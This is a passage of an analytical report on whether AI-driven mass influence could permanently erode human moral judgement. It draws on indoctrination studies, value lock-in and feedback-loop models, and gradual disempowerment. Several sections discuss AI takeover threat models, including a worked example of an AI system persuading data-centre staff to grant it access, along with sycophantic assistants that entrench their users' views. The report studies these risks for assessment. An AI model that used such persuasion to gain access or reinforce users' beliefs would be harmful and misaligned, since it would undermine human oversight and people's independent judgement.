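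China's social credit system has no single score. Two decades after Jiang's announcement there were hundreds of versions, and *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* (Szwajnoch, 2025) attributes the system to a fragmented bureaucracy. Some local authorities punished people for eating on the subway or refusing a Covid test, but *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* (The China Story) reports that such schemes rarely spread or linked up with others. Sesame Credit, which turned people's shopping habits into a three-digit score and probably inspired many of the foreign reports, belonged to a private company, Ant Financial.

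Some Chinese cities score their residents. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI of a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, describes one such scheme. It monitored and rewarded government employees more intensely than ordinary citizens. City residents had more chances of a reward, while rural residents faced more penalties. A scheme like this can be unfair and intrusive. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) treats social credit as a prominent example of government by algorithm.

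China's social credit system is poor conditioning by Skinner's standards. His pigeon got food the moment it raised its head, whereas a travel ban may come months after a debt goes unpaid. Such a ban works more like an ordinary legal penalty, and if people changed their behaviour to avoid it, that would not show that their values had changed. Other security platforms are probably a greater concern for state control in China. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* reports that these more invasive platforms have advanced quickly and with far fewer limits.

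### How far the cases agree

The four studies suggest that indoctrination works best on young people and where it fits existing beliefs, that its effects can outlast the regime by decades, and that they tend to fade once people encounter other views. Some of these points are better supported than others.

The evidence that young people are easier to change comes mainly from Nazi Germany. Both Chinese studies covered only young people, so they can't show whether older people would have changed less. In East Germany, the gap with West Germans was largest among the old. People born in or before 1930 differed from West Germans of the same age by 21 to 49 percentage points, compared with 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute this to older people having lived longer under communism. Selective emigration may also have contributed, because only people who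 were adults before 1961 could easily choose to leave. Under either explanation, it would be a mistake to assume that adults are safe from this kind of influence.

The evidence is stronger that indoctrination works better when it builds on existing beliefs. The Nazis produced the most committed anti-Semites where their message was already popular. Becker's criticism adds some support, because East Germany's rulers were promoting socialism in a region that had long voted for it. In China, lessons about trusting the government worked better than lessons about the environment. So a state, or an owner of the assistant, would probably find it easier to strengthen a prejudice that people already half accept than to introduce a new one. The assistant's habit of agreeing with its users would make this even easier.

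The evidence for fading comes mostly from East Germany, where the fading was substantial at first and then slowed. East Germans who had moved to the West were less than half as far from West German opinion as those who had stayed. Living among West Germans may have changed their views, but they may also have held more Western views before they moved.

### A population with no outside

All of these populations lived alongside societies that their states did not control. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after twelve years. East Germans received visitors from the West, and most could watch its television. Even limited contact may have mattered. In 1945 Western troops briefly held part of the future East Germany before handing it over to the Soviets. According to *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021), towns that Western troops had occupied were about 15 percentage points more likely to see protests in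 the uprising of 1953. People there may have remembered freer rule, or people in the towns that the Red Army had held from the start may have been more afraid to protest.

If one system of influence covered the whole world, the main ways these populations changed course would weaken or disappear. Nobody could move to a freer country, there would be no foreign news to unblock, and no foreign army could come in and replace the schoolteachers. Parents would also have learned the same things their children were being taught.

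Some views could still change. People can compare what officials tell them with what they see for themselves, and a textbook that praises officials' honesty is less convincing to someone who has paid a bribe. Some parents also teach their children to disagree. Voigtländer and Voth quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who said that his generation never had a chance unless their parents resisted, and that few did. Nobody knows how much these internal sources of dissent could change on their own, because none of the four studies covers a population that had no others.

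Chen and Yang's experiment also suggests that outside sources of information can exist and do almost no good. The assistant's users could read newspapers, consult a rival or ask a neighbour, but if they never felt the need, the company would have no reason to block these sources. News did not spread easily between the students either. When one of them read about a censored event, a roommate became only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. With three roommates, each reader would inform about 0.4 other people, and news dies out unless each informed person informs at least one more. Students may also have told friends who lived elsewhere, whom the experiment did not track. Chen and Yang calculate that giving every student both access and encouragement would have produced enough active readers to inform the whole student population.

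An assessor could use the same design to study reliance on the assistant. Users would be randomly assigned to two groups. Both would get free access to several independent advisers, and one would also receive small payments for consulting them over four months. If the paid group kept consulting the advisers after the payments ended, users' earlier lack of interest was probably habit, and public encouragement might overcome it. If they all went back to relying on the assistant, the existence of alternatives would be much less reassuring.

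### How the choice of cases could mislead

Researchers can study indoctrination freely only after a regime has fallen, or where the regime lets them ask questions. This could make indoctrination look weaker than it can be, because the regimes that controlled people most completely may also be the hardest to study. North Korea's population is probably the most isolated today. Outsiders can't survey it freely, and the refugees they interview are people who chose to leave.

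Selection also biases the evidence in the opposite direction, towards finding lasting effects. Nazi Germany attracts researchers because its indoctrination was so extreme, and a study that finds a lasting effect makes a better story than one that finds nothing. Voigtländer and Voth note that earlier scientific studies of indoctrination had typically found few systematic effects. Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence that policies to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century even backfired. Two studies from Germany and two from universities in Beijing are not enough to calculate a success rate for indoctrination in general.

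The studies also measured what people believed, but none tested whether they could still reconsider it. The East German results come closest to such a test. Many people who had spent most of their lives under a dictatorship changed their minds about the state between 1997 and 2002, so the regime had probably influenced their opinions without destroying their ability to revise them. The persistence of committed anti-Semites is harder to interpret, because someone who keeps a belief for fifty years may be unable to question it or may never have wanted to.

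## Judging whether the damage could be permanent

Some of the Germans who learned to hate Jews at school in the 1930s still hated them in old age, but Germany as a whole came to reject what the Nazis had taught. Mass influence can do terrible harm for generations and still wear off. It is an existential catastrophe only if nothing ever undoes it, so an assessor needs to know what ended such influence in the past and whether the same causes could fail to end it in future.

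| What ended the influence | Past example | How it could stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders died | China changed course after Mao's death | Rulers live indefinitely, or AI systems carry out their wishes |
| Outsiders defeated the regime or showed that life could be better | Allied armies in 1945, Western television in East Germany | One system of influence covers the whole world |
| Children grew up with other views | Younger East Germans were closer to Western opinion | The system itself raises and teaches each generation |
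| People inside rebelled or lost faith | Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991 | Rulers need nobody's cooperation, or nobody thinks of withholding it |

When dissent has worked, it has usually been because rulers depended on the dissenters. Troops can stop a coup by refusing orders, and workers can stop an economy by striking. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and clerks, rulers would need the consent of far fewer people, which is part of the worry about gradual disempowerment. Conditioning could also remove people's wish to dissent.

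### Why totalitarian states did not last

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian states, which try to remake how people behave, were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky. He concludes that they could have lasted much longer. Hitler lost power only because he lost a war that he need not have started, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Bad government did not end communist rule, which was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. The reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

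Totalitarian regimes were most vulnerable when a new leader took over. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms went further than he intended. Caplan thinks new leaders changed course mainly because they could compare their country with freer ones, which senior officials were especially likely to have visited. A regime can cut off contact with other countries, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it then falls behind its rivals and may eventually become too weak to resist them.

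A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials could not visit a better society, and it could stagnate without falling behind other countries. Technology could also help it last, though Caplan expects little from better surveillance, because the Soviet Union after Stalin already kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to such regimes came from secret doubters within the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might find these doubters, drugs might make them docile, and treatments that stopped a ruler from ageing would remove the need for a successor.

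Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
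| Only one country remains | 25% |

The estimate depends mostly on the number of countries. If the last two rows covered every possibility, an overall figure of 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. Caplan says the numbers involve guesswork, and they rest on little evidence, since he treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. Also, lasting a thousand years is not the same as being permanent.

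Critics have disputed both halves of the argument. Peter Huber argued in a book-length reply to Orwell that technology weakens tyrants, and photocopiers and fax machines did help people behind the Iron Curtain to organise. Caplan accepts this about the past but doubts that it will always hold. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people better than rival states do, and that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country subdue the rest. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but might not stay that way, and that modern communications would spread a breakthrough too quickly for one country to exploit it. The second reply may fail if AI could do years of military research in weeks, because a lead of a few months might then be enough.

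### Rulers that do not die

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AI could solve the problem of succession completely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error, and to build AGI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

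Digital storage makes the claim about preservation plausible. Suppose each stored copy of a symbol has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, that copies fail independently, and that a machine restores any damaged copy every year by majority vote. With three copies, the chance that most of them are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With eleven copies, it is about four in ten billion, and each further pair of copies makes it nearly thirty times smaller. Human institutions have nothing comparable, because each new generation of priests or officials understands the founding texts a little differently.

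Even a perfectly preserved text can be hard to apply. For example, an instruction to honour one's parents does not settle what to do about an AI copy of a dead father. An institution could restore an unchanged copy of the original AI to interpret the text whenever a difficult case came up. A more serious problem is that extra copies protect only against faults that arise separately in each copy. If the designers had misdescribed their values, or the AI had learned them slightly wrongly, every copy would contain the same mistake, and the future might be locked into something nobody had chosen.

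Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is possible, but that doesn't show anyone will build one. Someone would need AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, enough power to hold off every rival, and a wish to bind the future. The owner of the commercial assistant in the example has none of these, though it may one day have AI that reliable.

### Whether the effects would wash out

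In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people could shape the distant future in lasting ways other than by preventing extinction, which many people think is impossible. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists developments that could make the effects of early choices extremely persistent: institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to change themselves in lasting ways. He thinks several of these are fairly likely to happen within the lifetimes of people now alive, though he is not very confident.

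These developments relate to different rows of the first table. Immortal rulers would end succession, concentrated power would remove rivals, and designed beings could replace children who might have disagreed. The ability to change oneself comes closest to moral extinction. Someone who could adjust their own motives might remove their capacity for doubt, perhaps because doubt was painful, and would then have no reason to restore it.

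To see how much the objection requires, suppose there is a fixed chance each century that something dislodges a system of influence.

| Chance per century of being dislodged | Still in place after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

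A system with a 1% chance of ending each century would seem immovable to everyone who lived under it, but it would almost certainly not last a million years. To come close to permanence, a system would need a risk of ending that is tiny or keeps falling. MacAskill's list is best read as a set of ways that risk might fall. For instance, AGI-run institutions could study past failures and prevent them, which the Soviet Politburo mostly didn't try to do.

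However, the table may understate the danger. Removing one system of influence does not restore people's judgement if another replaces it. The damage would also be permanent if humanity died out before recovering, even if the system had lasted only a few centuries.

### If machines raised the children

Until now, children have mostly learned moral judgement from other people. They copy their parents, quarrel with friends, and notice that a grandmother and a teacher disagree. If machines became their main teachers and companions, children might stop learning their parents' values and might also miss the practice that teaches them to judge. The closest scenario in Caplan's chapter is a regime that breeds loyal citizens in test tubes and raises them in state "orphanages". Commercial tutors and companions could have a similar effect without coercion, because busy parents would choose them.

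Suppose each adult with the habit of independent judgement passes it on to an average of 0.8 adults in the next generation, and the population stays the same size. After ten generations, or about 250 years, the share of adults with the habit would fall to 11% of its original level. If the average were 0.99, the share would still be at 90% of that level. So the outcome depends heavily on whether children can also learn the habit in other ways, such as from one another, books or the machines.

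Children can sometimes rebuild what adults fail to pass on. Until the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua grew up apart and had no shared sign language. When new schools brought them together, they created one that no adult had taught them. Judgement differs from language, so this is only some evidence that children could rebuild judgement too. The Nicaraguan children also needed each other to do it, and children who spent their days with separate machine companions would lack that contact.

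People can also reject the way they were raised. Many Israeli kibbutzim had children live in communal houses, apart from their parents. Parents who had grown up in these houses often wanted their own children to sleep at home, and by the end of the 1990s the communal arrangement had almost disappeared. These parents could see how other Israelis lived, so the example is as much evidence for Caplan's point about outside comparison as for the resilience of children.

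Some groups would probably refuse machine tutors. The Amish limit technology and run their own schools, and their population of about 400,000 doubles roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would number 400 million in two centuries. No group grows so steadily for so long, but a small minority that raises its children itself can eventually become very important, unless someone suppresses it or wins over those children.

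Losing the old values would not by itself make the new ones permanent. A generation that inherited no values from its parents might invent its own, and its children might do the same. The new values would be permanent only if the machines also kept teaching them, or kept teaching children not to question them.

### A model of beliefs going round in a loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how beliefs could become locked in without a dictator. An AI learns what people believe and repeats it to them, they become surer of it, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence. In the paper's model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone makes a noisy measurement and keeps a private estimate based only on their own measurements. They also form an overall estimate, which combines the private one with what they have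 heard. The people talk only to the AI.

Two numbers describe trust:

- **λ<sub>1</sub>** is how much the AI trusts each person, which stands for how strongly it learns from users.
- **λ<sub>2</sub>** is how much each person trusts the AI.

A value of 0 means ignoring the other party's estimate, 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as precise as they say it is, and 1 means taking their stated precision at face value.

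The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. A woman tells the AI what she thinks, the AI mixes her view into its answer, and she takes the answer as independent support for what she thought already. Whether this does lasting harm depends on a threshold:

(N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> = 1

With N = 101 and both trust levels at 0.1, the left side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. If the AI becomes surer by one unit, each of the 100 people becomes surer by a tenth of a unit, for a total of ten. The AI then takes on a tenth of that total, or one unit, so the old evidence returns with the same weight as before. If both trust levels were 0.11, it would return with 1.21 times the weight, and the growth would compound.

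Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three levels. The middle column below follows from the same reasoning. It shows the weight a piece of evidence has after going round the loop 50 times, if it started with a weight of 1.

| (N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> | Weight after 50 times round | Where beliefs ended up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | At the truth |
| 1.0 | 1 | Close to the truth, but with too much confidence |
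| 1.1 | 117 | At a false value in every run |

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs still eventually reach the truth at the threshold. Above it, the influence of early evidence grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so new measurements eventually make no difference.

### How much the loop model proves

"False" in this theorem means only that the final belief is not exactly true. Suppose 100 people estimate a room's temperature, each typically wrong by five degrees. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about half a degree, and a group that locked in its early average would be stuck with roughly that error. More people would make the error smaller. A loop like this does serious damage when everyone starts with the same mistake and later evidence would have corrected it. For example, nearly all doctors once believed in bloodletting,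 and locking in that belief would have prevented later evidence from changing their minds.

The threshold is also suspiciously easy to pass when N is large. For a billion people, both trust levels need only exceed about 0.00003. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each member of a large group less, and that a poll of five million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI's trust in each person fell in inverse proportion to the number of people, group size would stop mattering, and the threshold would depend on the weight the AI gives the whole crowd, multiplied by people's trust in the AI. An AI that gave the crowd the weight of four typical people would pass it if λ<sub>2</sub> were above 0.25. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real assistant.

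The model also makes escape easy. Each person's private estimate keeps improving and never mixes with the AI's. If everyone's trust in the AI dropped to zero, they would return to their private estimates at the next step, and the false belief would be gone. The lock-in therefore depends on continued trust. Qiu and colleagues show that it can survive changes in trust, but only if they are slow and trust stays high enough. Real people might find escape harder, because they don't keep a separate record of what they would have thought without the AI. On the other hand, they may notice that an assistant is repeating their own opinions and discount what it says.

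Finally, the model is about beliefs that can be checked against a true answer, such as the temperature of a room. Values, such as how much a daughter owes her father, can't be measured this way. Confidence in a value could still grow through the same repetition, perhaps more easily, since no measurement would contradict it. But the theorem is about missing the truth, so an assessor can't use it to judge whether values have been damaged.

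### Simulated debates and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also ran the simulation with language models instead of equations. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. Each copy consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to the group's opinions, and then updated its view. In the best-documented run, about the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire, opinions began split between two camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, almost all of them were at about 0.9. On all four topics tested, the group ended near one end of the scale or the other.

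The instructions may have caused some of this. They told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and required them to take a clear stance instead of calling the issue complex. They also received no new evidence during the simulation. The simulation shows that the loop can make opinions uniform under favourable conditions, and small language models may adopt an expert's view more readily than people do.

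The real data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's underlying models through another website over about a year. One AI model picked out the ideas in each conversation, and another marked the 2.5% of ideas most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Qiu and colleagues then measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. They looked for a steady decline in variety and for a downward bend in the trend whenever a new version of a model, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one.

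| Test | Result for ideas about morality, politics or religion |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 conversations | Variety fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 conversations | Variety rose |
| Bend at three changes of version | Downward each time on the main measure, though for one change the other measures were unclear or pointed up |
| Same heavy users before and after changes | Variety fell on all measures, but only two of the four results were statistically significant |

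Variety also tended to fall with use among the heaviest users but rise among light users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users discover more uses over time, and that people who find the chatbot unhelpful leave. They call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why variety dropped when versions changed. A new version may attract different tasks. What people type is also an uncertain guide to what they believe, since someone who asks only about tax law for a month may have the same moral views as before. The results justify further study, but they do not show that anyone's beliefs are locked in.

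### An assistant that remembers who its user used to be

Three researchers at Google DeepMind modelled a different loop in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026. Each person in the model has their own assistant, which learns its user's values from past behaviour and gently pulls the user back towards them. Meanwhile the world changes, and so do the values that suit it. The main simulations included 1,000 people and their assistants.

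If the world changes at a steady rate, people's values trail behind it by a fixed number of steps:

lag = (1 ÷ w) × (1 + a ÷ m)

Here w is how quickly people learn from the world directly, a is how strongly the assistant pulls them back, and m is how quickly it updates its picture of them. The paper's standard settings are 0.05 for w and 0.1 for both a and m.

| Assistant | a | m | Lag in steps |
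|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 20 |
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Strong pull | 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| Strong pull, fast updates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

In one simulation, the world changed abruptly. People with a weak assistant soon adapted, but those with a strong one were still badly adapted when the simulation ended at step 150. They also kept using it heavily because it still agreed with them. The paper calls this a trust trap and shows that sycophancy would make it worse by hiding how outdated the assistant's picture of its user had become.

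The equations suggest, however, that these people were recovering slowly rather than stuck. At the standard settings for w and m, the gap would halve about every 90 steps with the strong assistant and every 32 with the weak one. If the world stopped changing, the assistant would catch up with its user and its pull would disappear. The paper also considers laws and institutions that follow public opinion. People who change slowly hold these institutions back, and the institutions in turn give people less reason to change. This feedback can severely delay change but does not stop it. If institutions respond as quickly as people learn, society without assistants changes at half the speed it otherwise would, and society with strong assistants changes at a seventh of the speed.

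An assistant that learns from its users delays changes in their values, but one that never updates its picture can hold those values in place. Setting m to zero in the same equations makes the assistant always pull towards one fixed set of values. With the standard pull, people settle two-thirds of the way from the values that suit their world to the assistant's, and stay there for as long as that pull continues. An extension of the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, in which developers choose some of the assistant's values, also produces a persistent pull towards uniformity.

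The paper proposes that an assistant should influence its user less, and update faster, when the user has fallen behind. But in the model, the world always moves in the right direction. If a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that kept reminding people of their earlier values might protect them, and one that adapted would help the change happen. The simulated population also has no births or deaths, so the model can't represent a generation that has never known other values.

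### What could end the assistant's influence

Suppose the billion-user assistant keeps weakening its users' sense of duty to their parents. The company retrains it on their ratings, so each new version learns from people whom the last one has already influenced. Qiu and colleagues model this loop. It could leave users more confident in the new view than the arguments for it justify, and replacing the model every year would not help if each replacement learned from the same users. An assessor could check what share of the ratings comes from people who used earlier versions, and whether the company weights other people's ratings separately.

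But if the assistant has a billion users, more than seven billion people still don't use it. The company has competitors and could be sold or go bankrupt, and governments can still intervene. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in 2023, and daily life there continued. As long as any of this remains true, the assistant's influence could last for decades and do great harm, but we would have good reason to expect it to end.

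The outlook would be much worse if three changes happened together. The other seven billion people could start using the same assistant, or rivals trained on its answers. The assistant could become the main companion of young children, who would have no earlier views to return to. And its owner could stop it learning from users and give it fixed values that no later owner could change. All three are possible, and the first two could happen for ordinary commercial reasons. The third would require someone to want it, or a mistake that nobody could correct.

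An assessor could learn from interruptions like Italy's. If a court suspended the assistant in one country for a year, researchers could ask people there about their duty to their parents before and after, and compare them with people in a similar country where it was still running. If the old sense of duty partly returned, that would show that the influence needed constant renewal. If adults' answers didn't change, it would be worth studying children separately, especially those who had discussed the question only with the assistant.

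## Placing the risk among models of AI catastrophe and estimating it

Even if the assistant's influence wore off within a few generations, it could help cause a different catastrophe before then. Mass influence can play three roles in a model of catastrophic risk. It can be the means by which an AI system or a group of people takes power, a risk factor that leaves society worse at handling other dangers, or the catastrophe itself. An assessor has to count different things for each role, as these invented figures show.

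| Role | What to count | Invented figures | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to a takeover | Takeovers that would fail without the influence | A 4% chance of an attempt, whose chance of success rises from 25% to 50% | 1 percentage point |
| Risk factor | Other catastrophes that a clearer-headed society would have prevented | The chance of such a catastrophe rises from 5% to 6% | 1 percentage point |
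| The catastrophe itself | Futures in which humanity permanently loses its moral judgement | A 6% chance of the damage, and a 2% chance that it is permanent | 0.12 percentage points |

On these figures, someone who asked only about moral extinction would miss most of the danger.

The role also determines which evidence matters. In the policy experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinion had gone after ten months. That counts heavily against a permanent change in values but much less against a takeover, because winning a vote or stealing a password requires people to stay persuaded only briefly. A takeover may not require a shift in average opinion either. If an AI system asks 1,000 employees of a data centre for access, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of agreeing, there is a 63% chance that at least one agrees. If access instead required approval from two specific employees, the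 chance would be one in a million.

Persuasion can also be dangerous when no AI system is seeking power. *Risks from AI Persuasion* (2021), by Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, argues that companies and ideological groups might get highly persuasive AI before anyone builds AI capable of a takeover, and use it to recruit and keep followers. That could give a group power, weaken public debate or entrench an ideology, so the concern covers all three roles. Later experiments support the premise that AI can be very persuasive, but the effects faded, which suggests that keeping followers is harder than winning them.

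Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but would make other disasters more likely. Mass influence could work the same way if people flattered by an AI assistant ignored warnings about a new disease. Such influence could also reduce the risk. A chatbot that weakens conspiracy beliefs, as one did in Costello's experiment, might make people more willing to accept a vaccine. An assessor therefore needs to estimate the chance of other catastrophes with and without the assistant.

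### Slow damage that ends in a collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

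The two hypotheses differ in their patterns of cause and effect. In the paperclip case, a single system affects everything at once, and each gain in its power makes the next one easier. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb part of society. One might destabilise markets while another spreads false news. These disturbances reinforce one another, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them.

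Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and faked recordings have made rational public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance is everywhere, and people no longer trust institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that distrust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

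Manipulation is a risk factor in this scenario. It leaves people unable to cooperate in a crisis, but the blackout and the wars do the final damage. Moral extinction does not need such a trigger. It could be complete when the last people able to question what they had learned died of old age, even if the power supply was working and the economy was growing. An early-warning system that looked only for crises would miss it.

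Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, says an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Slow damage could meet this requirement, because a slow process can still have a point of no return. If each generation taught its children a little less moral judgement, there would be a last generation able to reverse the decline, even if nobody noticed at the time.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but not that recovery would be impossible, since world output passed its 2019 level within two years. She also considers the complaint that so many interacting harms are impossible to predict, and answers that the complexity is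 realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. Her scenario shows how a collapse might happen, but it provides little basis for saying how likely one is until someone has built and tested such simulations.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could become permanent even if no AI system ever plotted to take power. Their argument has six steps:

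1. The economy, culture and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence, and these systems may drift away from what people want.
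4. Where these systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich company uses its money to change the law.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may even struggle to survive.

Consumers have influence in the economy because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. About 60% of American national income goes to workers. States also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can often ignore its citizens.

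The argument about culture is closer to the fear of mass influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas, customs and values compete, and spread or die out somewhat as organisms do. Until now, all of them have needed people to adopt them and pass them on, which has given people some protection. Practices that helped a community, such as recipes or ways of settling quarrels, tended to spread. Those that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when it lost out to others.

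AI can now write, recommend and discuss stories, and may increasingly do so with other AI systems. An ideology that spread mainly among machines could survive even if it ruined the people who believed it. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the most compelling one long before people learned to be wary of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome AI into culture anyway, because it offers patience and affection that are hard to get from other people. Once most conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who refuse to use it will also miss out on much of social life.

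Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and the case is only weak evidence that culture can spread without people, since Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating.

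Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and an extreme outcome. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but no longer has much effect on the wider world. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are livelier than ever but have little power within modern states. In the extreme one, people can no longer understand the culture around them, or they become tools in struggles between AI systems.

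Either outcome could count as moral extinction if it were permanent. The milder one might leave people able to judge but not to act, while the extreme one might take away their ability to judge. An assessor should say which outcome an estimate covers, because surveys of people's judgement would detect only the extreme one.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The protection that human hosts provide against harmful customs was never very strong. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without destroying the communities that practised it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection is imperfect. If it is also weak, people lose less when AI removes it, though foot-binding also shows how long a harmful custom can survive.

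The comparison with oil states has exceptions too. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Today's democracies would also have working institutions when AI began to replace their taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

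Many people also expect the public to notice the problem and institutions to correct one another. If workers lost their incomes, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an allowance. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem, because the state would then support its citizens instead of depending on them, and citizens would have less power to insist on fair treatment. In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares this way of reasoning to a shell game, because the difficulty always turns out to be somewhere else.

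The essay also discusses the serious possibility that future AI will solve the problem. If people had AI advisers that truly served them, the advisers could warn them early and help them negotiate rules that protected their influence. But a warning does not remove the incentive to ignore it. A company might learn from its own adviser that replacing human managers weakens everyone's position, and replace them anyway because its rivals were doing so. Societies have sometimes solved such problems, for instance by banning child labour even though each employer could profit from employing children.

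The argument is strongest as a description of pressures that already exist. It is weaker on permanence, because it depends on people losing both their present influence and every later chance to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for that, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

### Where lists of AI risks put lost agency

Lists of AI risks divide the subject differently, which affects who studies it and what they count. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a list of 24 risks in seven groups. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, proposes a shorter list of ways AI could become an existential risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, groups risks by whether they come from malicious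 use, malfunctions or wider effects on society.

| List | Loss of agency | Deliberate mass influence | Locked-in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human-computer interaction | Malicious actors and misuse | No separate category |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | "Enfeeblement" | "Eroded epistemics" | "Value lock-in" |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systemic risks | Malicious use | No separate category |

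Under the MIT list, an assistant that weakened people's judgement by flattering them would belong under human-computer interaction. If the care-home chain paid the company to produce the same effect, the case would belong under misuse. The users might end up in the same condition either way. This division helps a regulator decide whom to hold responsible, but it makes the total harm to people's judgement harder to see.

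The MIT categories also overlap. Loss of agency is defined as people handing key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce people's control, so that people may feel powerless or lose mental abilities. But damage to autonomy also appears under false information and overreliance on AI, and persuasion and manipulation are listed among AI's dangerous capabilities. One badly designed assistant could therefore fall under several categories.

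### What 272 experts thought

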